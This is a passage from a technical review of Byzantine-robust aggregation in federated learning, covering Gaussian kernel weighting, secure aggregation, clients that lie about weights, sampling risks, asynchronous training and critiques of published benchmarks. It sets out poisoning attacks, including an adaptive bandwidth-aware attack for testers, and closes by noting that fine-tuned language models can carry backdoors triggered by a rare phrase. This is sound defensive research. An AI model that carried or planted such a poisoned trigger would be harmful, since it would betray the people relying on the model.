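With $n$ clients and $p$ parameters, each distance takes $p$ subtractions, $p$ squarings and $p$ additions. Each client's term in the weighted average takes another $p$ multiplications and $p$ additions. One pass therefore requires about $5np$ operations, plus $n$ exponentials, which are negligible. Krum's pairwise distances require $3p\,n(n-1)/2$ operations, as many as $0.3(n-1)$ kernel passes.

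For the MNIST experiment of Li and colleagues, with 20 clients and 931,080 parameters, the figures are:

| Step | Distances | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel pass | 20 | 93 million |
| Coordinate-wise median, by sorting | None | About 80 million |
| Krum | 190 | 531 million |

The median and three passes together take about two thirds as much computation as Krum. An ordinary processor finishes either in a fraction of a second, so the difference hardly matters at this size. With 1,000 clients, one pass takes 4.7 billion operations and Krum takes 1.4 trillion.

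Memory may be the tighter limit. A server that only averages can add each update to a running total and discard it, but a kernel rule uses every update in each pass, so the server must store them all. In single precision, this takes 74 MB for 20 clients and 3.7 GB for 1,000.

Variants of Krum that estimate the number of Byzantine clients $f$ still need the pairwise distances. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, look for a jump in each client's sorted distances to the others and treat the clients beyond it as Byzantine. In their tests with 100 clients, the server needs 4,950 distances per round, which take about as much computation as 30 kernel passes.

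### Kernel weights under secure aggregation

In a common design for secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. The server therefore can't compute a client's distance from the centre or the weight that depends on it.

Pillutla and colleagues solve this problem for RFA, their geometric-median rule, by having the clients compute the weights:

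1. The server sends the current centre $c$ to the clients.
2. Client $i$ computes the distance $d_i$ of its own update from $c$ and the weight $\alpha_i/\max(\nu, d_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is its share of the training examples and $\nu$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. The client masks its weight, and its update multiplied by that weight, and sends both.
4. The server adds up what it receives and divides one sum by the other to get the new centre.

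Pillutla and colleagues repeat this three times per round, which triples the communication of plain averaging. Each client must keep its update fixed across all three repetitions.

The same scheme works with kernel weights. If the server also sends the bandwidth $h$, each client can compute $k_i = \exp(-d_i^2/2h^2)$ in step 2, and one secure average then computes one kernel pass exactly. With three passes on the MNIST model, each client uploads 11 MB per round instead of 3.7 MB, before any encryption overhead.

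The starting centre and the bandwidth are harder to compute because medians are not sums. The server can run RFA first and use its result as the starting centre. For the bandwidth, the clients can divide the range of distances into bins. Each client sends a list with a one for the bin that contains its distance and zeros for the others, and the secure sum of these lists is a histogram from which the server can read the median distance. If the clients also send $k_i^2$, the server can still compute the effective number of clients, $(\sum_i k_i)^2/\sum_i k_i^2$, which is its main warning of a bad centre.

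A narrow kernel weakens the privacy that secure aggregation provides. If one client gets nearly all the weight, the weighted average is nearly that client's update. A dishonest server could cause this by sending a tiny bandwidth and a centre close to the update it wants to see. Clients can protect themselves by refusing any bandwidth below an agreed minimum.

### Clients that lie about their weights

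The published algorithm for the γ-mean has each client compute its own weight, and Li and colleagues describe no check on the weights clients report. A single dishonest client can therefore control the aggregate, as it can under plain averaging.

In the five-client example with the centre at (1.0, 0.2) and $h = 0.3$, the four honest weights add up to 3.79. To move the aggregate to (−1.0, −0.2), the attacker sends (−8.57, −1.72) and claims a weight of 1. The kernel would give this update a weight of about $10^{-230}$, but under secure aggregation the server sees neither the update nor the claimed weight.

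Pillutla and colleagues state that no rule built from secure averages can withstand clients that misbehave during the aggregation. They claim protection only against clients that send a corrupted update but then follow the remaining steps. That protection covers a phone with mislabelled data or a faulty sensor, but not an attacker who has rewritten the client software.

If the server can see the updates, it should compute the weights itself, which removes the problem. Otherwise, the operator has a few options:

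- Pillutla and colleagues suggest secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can prove which code they ran. Every client then needs suitable hardware.
- Clients could send $k_i(u_i - c)$ instead of $k_iu_i$. An honest client's vector is then never longer than $0.61h$, the maximum pull of the Gaussian kernel. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing the value, could enforce this limit and a weight between 0 and 1. A liar would then have about as much pull as an attacker at the most damaging distance, but proofs about vectors with a million entries are expensive.
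- The server could run secure aggregation within small groups and apply kernel weights to the group averages, which it can see. This has the drawback of bucketing: one Byzantine client can control its group's average. With 20 clients in five groups, three attackers in different groups control the majority.

### Reported sample sizes

Clients can also lie about how much data they have, and Al-Masri describes no check on the dataset sizes that FedTether uses in its weights. RFA is more exposed because its centre, the geometric median, also depends on these sizes. A client that claims more examples than all the others combined makes the median equal to its own update.

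Li and colleagues avoid this by giving clients equal initial weights, but that wastes information when some clients have many more examples than others. In 2021, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler proposed a compromise called truncated weights. The server sets a cap $U$, and a client $i$ that reports $s_i$ examples counts as having $\min(s_i, U)$.

Suppose one hospital has 10,000 records and nine others have 1,000 each, their data are IID, and the variance of an honest update is inversely proportional to the number of records. The table shows how much each scheme adds to the variance of the average when there is no attack, and the share of the weight a small hospital gets, before kernel weighting, if it claims a million records.

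| Weights | Extra variance without an attack | Share of the lying client |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sizes | None | 98% |
| Sizes capped at 3,000 | 31% | 21% |
| Equal | 73% | 10% |

Equal weights are the safer default when clients hold similar amounts of data or the operator can't verify the sizes they claim. Truncating the claimed sizes makes sense when they vary widely, provided that $f$ clients who all claim the maximum still hold well under half the total weight. A consortium of hospitals may be able to audit the sizes and use them directly. Under secure aggregation, the server can't apply a cap because it doesn't see the claimed sizes.

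The operator can also divide the bandwidth by $\sqrt{s_i}$, much as Zhao and colleagues tighten their Huber threshold for larger clients, so that an attacker gains less from claiming a large dataset. If the rule also multiplies the weight by $s_i$, the client's maximum pull grows only with $\sqrt{s_i}$, so claiming 100 times as many examples increases it tenfold. But differences between hospitals' patients do not shrink as their datasets grow, so the narrower bandwidth would penalise large hospitals with unusual patients.

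### When a sample contains too many attackers

Even if most clients are honest, a random sample of them may not be. Al-Masri tested FedTether with 50 clients, of which 15 were Byzantine, and sampled 20 per round. On average, a sample contains six Byzantine clients, but the number $X$ varies. The probability that at least half the sample is Byzantine is

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{15} \frac{\binom{15}{k}\binom{35}{20-k}}{\binom{50}{20}} \approx 0.014 .$$

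The chance that at least ten of the 20 clients are Byzantine is 1.4% per round. Over the 25 rounds that Al-Masri uses elsewhere for the same dataset, the probability of at least one such round is $1-(1-0.014)^{25}$, or about 30%. Over 1,000 rounds, it would happen about 14 times. In most of these rounds, exactly ten clients are Byzantine, which leaves the server with two groups of equal size. A single such round can do great damage, because nothing then limits how far colluders can move the aggregate.

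The simplest remedy is a larger sample:

| Clients sampled out of 50 | At least half Byzantine in a given round | At least once in 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 96% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 30 | 0.007% | 0.2% |
| 31 or more | Impossible | Impossible |

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a general formula for a sufficient sample size. To have at most $g$ Byzantine clients among $m$ sampled ones in all of $T$ rounds, with probability at least $P$, it is enough that

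$$m \ge \frac{\ln\left(T/(1-P)\right)}{D(g/m,\, f/n)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

where $g/m$ lies between $f/n$ and one half. With 30% Byzantine clients, about 95 per round are enough to keep an honest majority through 25 rounds with 99% probability, and about 140 are enough for 1,000 rounds. These figures hold even for millions of phones. For small federations the formula is too cautious. With 50 clients it would have the server sample all of them, although 31 are enough.

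Sampling also has a cost when every sample has an honest majority. In the analysis of Allouah and colleagues, the error that remains after long training is of order

$$\frac{g}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + G^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise, $K$ is the number of local training steps and $G^2$ bounds the variance between honest clients' gradients. The factor is $g/m$ instead of $f/n$ because the rule has to withstand the worst sample. With 20 clients sampled and $g=9$, it is 0.45 instead of 0.30. More local steps reduce the part due to noise, provided that the steps are small enough.

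If the sample can't be larger, the server can limit the length of the aggregate, for instance to a small multiple of its usual length in recent rounds. Attackers who dominate one sample can still choose the direction of the step, but later rounds may be able to repair the damage. Malinovsky and colleagues use clipping to withstand rounds in which attackers dominate the sample. Their analysis relies on occasional rounds in which every client takes part, and Allouah and colleagues point out that the remaining error may be larger when these full rounds are rarer.

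### Updates that arrive late

A server that sets a deadline and ignores late clients can run a kernel rule as usual, since the rule doesn't need a fixed number of updates. But attackers can make sure they are always on time. If a sample of 20 clients includes six Byzantine ones and five honest clients miss the deadline, the Byzantine share rises from 30% to 40%.

Asynchronous training avoids waiting altogether. The server applies each update when it arrives and sends the client a new model straight away. Krum and the medians can't work this way because they compare the updates with one another. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, show that rules built around a known centre can. If the server fixes a centre $a$ beforehand, it can write the aggregate as

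$$a + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi(u_i-a) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left[a+\psi(u_i-a)\right],$$

where $\psi$ is a function that limits the effect of distant updates. Each term depends on only one update, so the server can apply it at once. Centred clipping has this form.

The server needs the side information, which for centred clipping is the centre and the clipping radius. Suppose a robust rule were the average of $f(u_i)$ for some function $f$ that uses no side information. If all clients send $a$, the rule must return $a$, so $f(a)=a$ for every $a$. The rule is then the plain mean, which one attacker can control.

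Gaussian weights fit the formula of Otsuka and colleagues with $\psi(x) = x\exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2/2h^2)$, though they do not discuss this case. Their formula divides by the number of clients, whereas the usual kernel rule divides by the total weight, which the server doesn't know until all updates have arrived. In the nine-client example, starting from the median of 1.2 with $h=0.5$, dividing by nine gives 1.11 instead of 1.016, because the four attackers still count in the denominator. The server could correct for this by dividing by the previous round's total weight, which would then be part of the side information along with the centre and the bandwidth.

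A proof by Otsuka and colleagues for a rule that drops every update farther than $R$ from the centre also applies to the version that divides by $n$. If $V^2$ bounds the expected squared distance of an honest update from the centre and $\delta$ bounds the Byzantine share, then setting $R = V/\sqrt\delta$ keeps the expected squared error below $10\,\delta V^2$. The proof requires limits on how far each attacker can move the aggregate and on how much the rule distorts honest updates. The Gaussian kernel with $h=R$ satisfies both, so the same bound holds. But $V$ measures distance from the chosen centre, so the bound gets worse if the centre is out of date. Otsuka and colleagues use the previous round's aggregate as the centre, limited to a maximum length.

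Asynchronous training also allows flooding, in which a Byzantine client sends far more updates than the others. Otsuka and colleagues' method, Throttle, gives a client's first update in a round weight $1/n$ and its later ones weights $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on, for some $q>1$. One client's total weight is therefore at most $1/n + 1/(q-1)$. The server applies the robust rule only to first updates and limits the length of later ones. Once every client has responded, the server discards any unfinished work and restarts all clients from the same model.

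Raising $q$ limits the influence of attackers who send repeated updates, but it also discounts the extra work of fast honest clients. At $q=1.5$, a value from the experiments without attackers, one client's repeated updates can have twice the combined weight of all first updates. Keeping five attackers' repeated updates to a tenth of the first updates' combined weight requires $q=51$, which gives the extra work of fast honest clients almost no weight. A Byzantine client can also keep a round open by never responding, so an operator would need to add a time limit.

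Otsuka and colleagues tested Throttle on MNIST with centred clipping and five Byzantine clients (their paper gives the total number of clients as both 25 and 20). Throttle stayed accurate even when the attackers sent about 94% of all updates. Under inner product manipulation, however, it reached only about 60% accuracy, while two competing methods that use momentum reached 94% and 96%. All clients drew their examples from the same dataset, so the experiment does not show how Throttle performs on non-IID data.

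## Testing the defence and reading published comparisons

An operator can test an aggregation rule by simulation before any real client takes part. The operator splits a public dataset among simulated clients, makes some of them Byzantine, trains the model and measures its accuracy on test data. The result depends heavily on the simulation's design. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 30% of them used only MNIST, which Khan and colleagues consider intrinsically robust to poisoning, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

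*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that all the baseline rules, including plain averaging, stayed above 98% accuracy on MNIST when 20% to 30% of clients were attackers. A new defence that scores 98% under those conditions therefore does no better than plain averaging, which has no defence. When 40% of clients were attackers, plain averaging still reached 92.9%, while GeoMed, a rule based on the geometric median, fell to about 88%.

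### A test protocol

The following steps avoid the most common mistakes:

1. Choose a dataset harder than MNIST and as close as possible to the real task. Split it among about as many clients as the federation will have, in at least three ways: IID, moderately non-IID and strongly non-IID.
2. Train with the plain mean and no attack, then with the robust rule and no attack. The difference in accuracy is what the defence costs when nobody attacks.
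3. Run the plain mean under every attack and at every Byzantine share.
4. In the same cases, average only the honest updates. A real server could not do this, but a simulation can.
5. Run the robust rule at Byzantine shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Include loud attacks, stealthy attacks and an attack designed for the rule.
6. Repeat everything with at least ten random seeds, using the same seeds for every rule.
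7. Report the accuracy after the last round in every case, and each rule's worst result over all attacks.

Step 3 identifies the attacks that can do harm. In *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024), plain averaging with 100 clients reached 98.8% accuracy without an attack. With 10% Byzantine clients, it fell to 49.9% under sign-flipping, 57.9% under Gaussian noise and 10.1% when the attackers sent vectors of identical values. The coordinate-wise median helped, staying above 97% in all three cases. However, these figures are the highest accuracy reached during 10,000 iterations. A model that trains well and then collapses would still get a high score, which is why step 7 uses the accuracy after the last round.

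Step 4 gives a realistic upper limit. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) uses such a baseline and calls it the clairvoyant method. If the robust rule falls short of it, the rule has either let attackers in or shut honest clients out. If both fall short of the mean without an attack, the model is missing the Byzantine clients' data, which no aggregation rule can replace. (The same paper tests only sign-flipping, so its results say little about stealthy attacks.)

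A fair comparison gives each aggregation rule the same number of candidate settings, chooses among them on a separate dataset, and keeps the chosen setting for all attacks. Choosing the best bandwidth for each attack would produce results that no operator could match, because the operator does not know which attack is coming. The optimiser should also be the same for every rule. In MNIST tests under bit-flipping, *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) reports 86% accuracy with its own optimiser and 77% to 79% with a baseline optimiser, using the same aggregation rules.

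The number of seeds determines how small a difference the test can detect. If the difference in accuracy between two rules has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about ±3.7 points with five seeds and ±1.4 points with 20. Using the same seeds for every rule helps because each pair of runs then starts from the same model and the same split of the data.

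*Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) is a good example of careful reporting. It uses 20 seeds and makes 160 paired comparisons between its two new algorithms and ten others. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so it applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Both new algorithms beat all ten others under the Min-Max attack, but without an attack, a different method was the most accurate, at 89.7% on MNIST.

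Overall accuracy can hide harm to a minority of clients, so the tester should also measure accuracy on each class and on each client's own test data. A simulation allows two more measurements with almost no extra computation. One is the average weight of each honest client, which shows whether the kernel is removing clients with unusual data. The other is the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean, divided by $r$, the root-mean-square distance of honest updates from their mean. This ratio measures the aggregation error directly and is much less noisy than test accuracy.

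The full protocol takes 750 training runs for each rule. Six attacks at four Byzantine shares, plus the case without an attack, make 25 cases, and each is run with three data splits and ten seeds. A faster way to start is to save the honest updates from a few rounds of one run, add attacks to them and compute the aggregation error without further training. This exposes a bad starting centre or bandwidth, but it cannot show whether small errors add up over hundreds of rounds.

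### An attacker who knows the bandwidth

Standard attacks were designed with other rules in mind, so they may miss a kernel rule's weakest point. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2024) designs attacks from a rule's sensitivity curve, which shows how far the aggregate moves as one update changes. In its MNIST tests, an attack of this kind reduced accuracy the most of the attacks compared, and it lowered accuracy under a coordinate-wise Huber rule to the level of random guessing.

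For a Gaussian kernel, the tester can build a similar attack with a short search in every round:

1. Compute the honest mean $\bar u$ and choose a harmful direction $p$ of length 1, such as $-\bar u/\lVert\bar u\rVert$.
2. Try about ten distances $d$ between $0.25h$ and $3h$. For each one, let all the colluders send $\bar u + d\,p$.
3. Run the server's complete procedure on each set of updates, including the estimates of the centre and the bandwidth.
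4. Use the distance that moves the aggregate farthest along $p$.

Tests should run the complete procedure, because the colluders' updates also affect the median and the bandwidth. For a rule with a dead zone, the search should include distances just inside the zone's edge. Some runs should also split the attackers into two groups, so that one displaces the centre or widens the scale while the other pulls the aggregate. Keeping $p$ the same in every round is another useful variation.

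In theory, when 20% of clients collude, the kernel is well centred and honest updates are about equally far from the centre, a bandwidth of one to two times the median distance should limit the shift to roughly $0.2r$ to $0.3r$. A much larger measured shift suggests a displaced centre, a few honest clients with very distant updates, or a programming error.

### The γ-mean experiments of 2022

Li and colleagues tested the simple γ-mean on three image datasets in 2022. On MNIST, with two Byzantine clients out of 20, it kept its 96% accuracy under attack, and the two medians had the next-highest accuracy. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, followed the same pattern.

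The third dataset contained chest X-rays of children, which the model had to classify as normal or showing pneumonia. One of the nine clients was Byzantine. The test set had 624 images, 390 of them with pneumonia.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Pneumonia cases missed without attack | Pneumonia cases missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0% | Training failed | 103 | – |
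| Coordinate-wise median | 82.9% | 55.6% | 63 | 271 |
| Geometric median | 86.1% | Training failed | 30 | – |
| Simple γ-mean | 81.4% | 83.2% | 8 | 11 |

The γ-mean was the only rule that still worked under the attack. The coordinate-wise median did worse than a model that labels every image as pneumonia, which would score 62.5%. The γ-mean was 1.8 points (11 images) more accurate with the attacker than without, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone. The table reports only one result per case, so differences of a few points between rules are weak evidence.

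Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the model makes. Under attack, the model trained with the γ-mean detected 97% of the pneumonia cases but misclassified 94 of the 234 normal images as pneumonia. Li and colleagues consider a missed pneumonia case the worse error, so this may be acceptable, but a hospital would want to know the false-alarm rate.

The failure of the geometric median is suspicious. With one attacker out of nine and honest updates spread evenly in all directions, it should in theory lie only about $0.13r$ from the honest mean, however extreme the attack. Its calculation may have stopped too early or failed numerically. If so, the experiment compared the γ-mean with a faulty implementation of the closest alternative.

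The larger problem is that the attack was easy to stop. The Byzantine clients sent random numbers centred on 5, which are so large that almost any bandwidth, or a generous limit on the length of updates, would have stopped them. The experiments do not include a stealthy attack or an attacker who knows $\gamma$.

### MCA in the 2026 comparison

*Robust Federated Learning* reports tests of maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA), also called Gaussian kernel weighting, on three datasets with IID and non-IID data. According to the paper, only MCA withstood all the mainstream attacks. In their July 2026 comparison, Wang and colleagues found that MCA failed badly against two attacks.

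Their MNIST tests had 20 clients and a heterogeneity of 0.5, meaning they distributed half the training data at random and the other half in order of digit. Each client sent a momentum vector in each of 1,500 rounds. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, for MCA, Huber and their own truncated-quadratic (TQ) rule, with five and seven Byzantine clients.

| Attack | MCA, 5 | Huber, 5 | TQ, 5 | MCA, 7 | Huber, 7 | TQ, 7 |
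|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| ALIE | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| Mimic | 96.6 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Label-flipping | 97.1 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 96.8 |
| IPM | 76.6 | 32.3 | 96.3 | 12.9 | 81.5 | 96.5 |
| Bit-flipping | 13.1 | 9.8 | 95.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 95.4 |
| Worst case | 13.1 | 9.8 | 95.0 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 91.5 |

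MCA was slightly better than TQ under the two stealthy attacks, ALIE and mimic. Its accuracy was close to random guessing under bit-flipping, and under inner product manipulation (IPM) it dropped from 76.6% with five attackers to 12.9% with seven. The worst case matters because an attacker can choose the attack. With five attackers, MCA was more accurate than the trimmed mean under four of the six attacks, but its worst result was 13.1%, compared with 87.9% for the trimmed mean.

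The cut-off formula may explain why TQ is weak against ALIE. If there are seven attackers, the updates are roughly normal and the search has reached the honest mean, the formula gives a cut-off of about $0.9r$. TQ would then exclude many honest clients but keep all the attackers, because ALIE places its updates at $0.84r$ or closer.

Accuracy varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Huber averaged 32.3% under IPM with a standard deviation of 47 points, which can only happen if some runs trained well and others collapsed. MCA averaged 76.6% with a standard deviation of 10 points. With six attackers and a heterogeneity of 0.7, MCA averaged 51.2% under IPM with a standard deviation of 31 points. For results like these, each run's accuracy would be more informative than the average.

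On CIFAR-10, with 25 clients and a heterogeneity of 0.4, MCA did not collapse under bit-flipping attacks, but IPM attacks remained a serious problem. The last column shows RFA, which uses the geometric median.

| Attack | MCA, 2 attackers | TQ, 2 attackers | MCA, 4 attackers | TQ, 4 attackers | RFA, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 71.2 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| ALIE | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 53.3 |
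| Mimic | 71.5 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 69.5 |
| Label-flipping | 70.1 | 71.7 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IPM | 41.3 | 71.6 | 32.2 | 68.2 | 54.7 |
| Bit-flipping | 67.4 | 67.4 | 59.4 | 68.4 | 62.3 |

With four attackers, MCA's accuracy ranged from 32% to 72% depending on the attack, while TQ's stayed between 68% and 72%. TQ again did best when Wang and colleagues tried mixed attacks, in which six Byzantine clients each used a different attack, or 12 clients used the six attacks in pairs.

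Some of the printed "worst case" figures are wrong. For RFA with three attackers on CIFAR-10, the worst case is given as 64.56%, but RFA reached only 56.81% under IPM. Correcting these errors changes the ranking of some other rules, but TQ still has the highest worst case. More importantly, none of the results tables includes the plain mean or training without an attack. Readers therefore cannot tell how much each rule reduces accuracy, or whether the Gaussian noise was strong enough to harm an undefended model.

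### Did the bandwidth cause MCA's failures?

Wang and colleagues blame the kernel width, which they based on the original MCA paper, and say that the rule needs an adaptive width. The results suggest that the kernel was too wide. A kernel that is too narrow discards honest clients, which should have reduced MCA's accuracy under ALIE and mimic. Instead, MCA was among the most accurate rules under both attacks, with results almost the same as Huber's, as one would expect if it was giving nearly all updates similar weights.

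A fixed bandwidth could also explain why IPM became more effective with seven attackers. Wang and colleagues set the attack's strength so that the attackers together push three times as hard as the honest clients. If the honest clients have nearly full weight, the aggregate reverses once each attacker's weight exceeds one third. For an attack at distance $d$ from the centre, this happens when

$$h > \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\ln 3}} \approx 0.67\,d .$$

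With five attackers, $d$ is ten times the length of the honest mean, and the aggregate reverses when $h$ is more than 6.7 times that length. With seven attackers, each one can push less to reach the same total, so $d$ falls to 6.6 lengths and a bandwidth of 4.4 lengths is enough to reverse the aggregate. A fixed bandwidth of 5 or 6 lengths would therefore stop five attackers from reversing the aggregate but not seven.

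The same reasoning could explain intermediate results such as 76.6% and 41.3%. As the model improves, the honest mean gets shorter, and the IPM vectors shrink with it. Eventually they fit inside a fixed kernel and start to push the model backwards. The honest mean then grows again, the IPM vectors move back out of the kernel, and training resumes. Accuracy may settle at the level where these effects balance. This is only a hypothesis, but logging the attackers' weights could confirm or disprove it.

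Bandwidth alone cannot explain the collapse under bit-flipping on MNIST. With five attackers, RFA fell to 21.6% and Krum to 12.6%, although neither has a bandwidth. TQ also measures the distance between whole vectors, but it reached 95.8%. The published results do not explain this difference, though TQ's narrower cut-off may have helped.

The comparison was a fair test of MCA as originally published, but not of Gaussian weights in general. TQ re-estimated its cut-off from the updates, and in the main tests it was given the true number of attackers. MCA had neither advantage. Having the true number probably made little difference, since Wang and colleagues found that TQ was about as accurate when they gave it the largest possible number instead. Re-estimating the scale is likely to matter much more. The result of a redescending rule also depends on its starting point, and the main text gives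 MCA's number of passes, ten, but not its starting centre.

A fairer comparison would start both rules from the coordinate-wise median and set MCA's bandwidth to a multiple of the median distance in every round. This might not fully solve the problem. Suppose $r$ is five times the length of the honest mean, as can happen late in training with non-IID data, and the median distance is about $r$. The five IPM attackers then lie $2r$ from the honest mean. With $h=2r$, each attacker has a weight of 0.61, and one pass from the honest mean returns $-0.86\bar u$, a step in the wrong direction. With $h=r$, it returns $0.31\bar u$, a short step in the right direction. Training could therefore succeed or fail depending on whether $h$ is one or two times the median distance, so an operator should test both values against strong IPM.

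### FedTether

Al-Masri tested FedTether, the kernel rule with a dead zone, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine. The data were strongly non-IID, and each result is the accuracy after 25 rounds, averaged over five seeds. A further test used 50 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, and sampled 20 per round. The table gives the results in per cent and uses the fixed version of FedTether.

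| Rule | ALIE, 10 clients | Sign-flipping, 10 clients | Gaussian noise, 10 clients | ALIE, 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 | 61.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 | 44.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 | 51.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 22.5 |
| RFA | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 | Not tested |
| FedTether | 68.5 | 60.0 | 72.4 | 60.1 |

With ten clients, FedTether was within half a point of the best rule under all three attacks. This is stronger evidence than a test on one attack, because every other rule fell well behind the best one under at least one of the three. Al-Masri kept FedTether's settings the same throughout the study and gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, so the comparison did not favour FedTether in that respect.

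The three attacks test different parts of the rule. The Gaussian noise was large, and FedTether, RFA, Multi-Krum and the median all handled it. Sign-flipping did less damage, and FedTether led FedAvg by 4.9 points. That lead could be due to chance, because FedAvg's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points over the five seeds.

The claim that FedTether is better than RFA depends on the ALIE attack, under which FedTether led by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 10.4). It did well there because it behaved almost exactly like FedAvg, and ALIE barely hurts plain averaging. Rules that withstood the Gaussian noise reached 72% to 73%, a rough estimate of the accuracy without an attack. Relative to that estimate, FedAvg lost about 4 or 5 points under ALIE, while the coordinate-wise median, one of the attack's intended targets, lost about 22.

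Al-Masri's version of ALIE was also weaker than the original. The attackers did not coordinate, observe other clients' updates or adapt to the defence. The evaluation lacks a test against colluding attackers who stay just inside the dead zone, where they keep full weight, and push in the same direction every round.

When Al-Masri raised the number of ALIE attackers to four out of ten, FedTether kept 56.6% accuracy, while the median fell to 31.8% and Multi-Krum to 14.8%. FedAvg was slightly more accurate than FedTether on both CIFAR-100 (35.5% against 35.3%) and MNIST (98.7% against 98.1%). All of these tests used ALIE, so they show that FedTether loses little accuracy when plain averaging is already adequate.

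The 50-client run has the same limitation. It shows that FedTether still behaves like FedAvg when the server samples clients, but it does not include a loud attack. An operator who samples clients would have to separately test what happens when loud attackers dominate a sample.

### Independent benchmarks

Whoever proposes a rule usually also chooses the attacks, the competing rules and their settings, so the comparison may favour the new rule. Independent benchmarks reduce this problem by testing many rules under the same conditions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, say that researchers usually evaluate defences in isolation and with inconsistent set-ups. Their open-source benchmark, FLPoison, contains 15 attacks and 17 defences and supports three federated learning algorithms. They say that Krum, the coordinate-wise median and RFA already handle Gaussian noise and simple sign-flipping.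 A kernel rule that withstands only those attacks therefore has no demonstrated advantage over older methods.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a Python library for the same purpose. The user sets the aggregation rule, the attack, the degree of heterogeneity and the experiment's other settings in one configuration file.

Neither benchmark appears to include a Gaussian kernel rule. Zhang and colleagues chose mostly highly cited and commonly compared methods, which favours older rules. Several recent comparisons have the same gap. Parsa and colleagues compared their learned weights with Krum, Bulyan (which combines Krum with a trimmed mean), the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Huber. One of their MNIST tests had 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, and five runs per rule. *Improving $(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation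 and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) tested Krum, Bulyan and GeoMed on four image datasets, with and without attacks. Aggregating each layer separately and using cosine distance instead of the usual distance improved accuracy by up to 16%. A kernel rule might benefit from the same change, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Outside the papers that introduced kernel rules, MCA appears in the comparison by Wang and colleagues and in the tests of H+ by Zuo and colleagues, but both groups were presenting their own methods. An operator can partly make up for the shortage of independent tests by adding a kernel rule to ByzFL or FLPoison, since the rule is just a function that turns a list of updates into one vector.

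The federations tested were also small, with between 9 and 50 clients in the γ-mean experiments on real data, the TQ comparison and the FedTether tests. Khan and colleagues distinguish small federations, such as those of hospitals or banks, from networks of phones, where the server samples a tiny fraction of thousands or even billions of devices. Results from small federations may not hold for phone networks, because the share of Byzantine clients, the sampling and the amount of data per client all differ.

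### Tests on language models

There is even less evidence for language models. In *FedEAT*, Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the geometric median to combine client updates when fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular task). They note that robust aggregation has not been extensively validated in this setting. Their threat model does not cover poisoned client updates, because the attacker alters the model's inputs and does not control any clients.

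*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* includes Byzantine clients in a language-modelling test. It measures perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Under bit-flipping, its optimiser reached a perplexity of 10.2 with RFA and 10.3 with either Krum or the coordinate-wise median. The choice of rule made little difference, but the test used only three seeds and did not include a kernel rule. Wang and colleagues list training settings for a language task but report no results for it in the main text.

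An operator who fine-tunes a language model has to run the protocol from the beginning, because clients often train only a small set of added parameters to save computation, and a kernel bandwidth from an image experiment would be on the wrong scale. The test should also cover backdoors. A model can have good perplexity on ordinary text and still produce the attacker's output when the prompt contains a rare phrase, so the tester needs to measure both perplexity and how often the phrase triggers that output.
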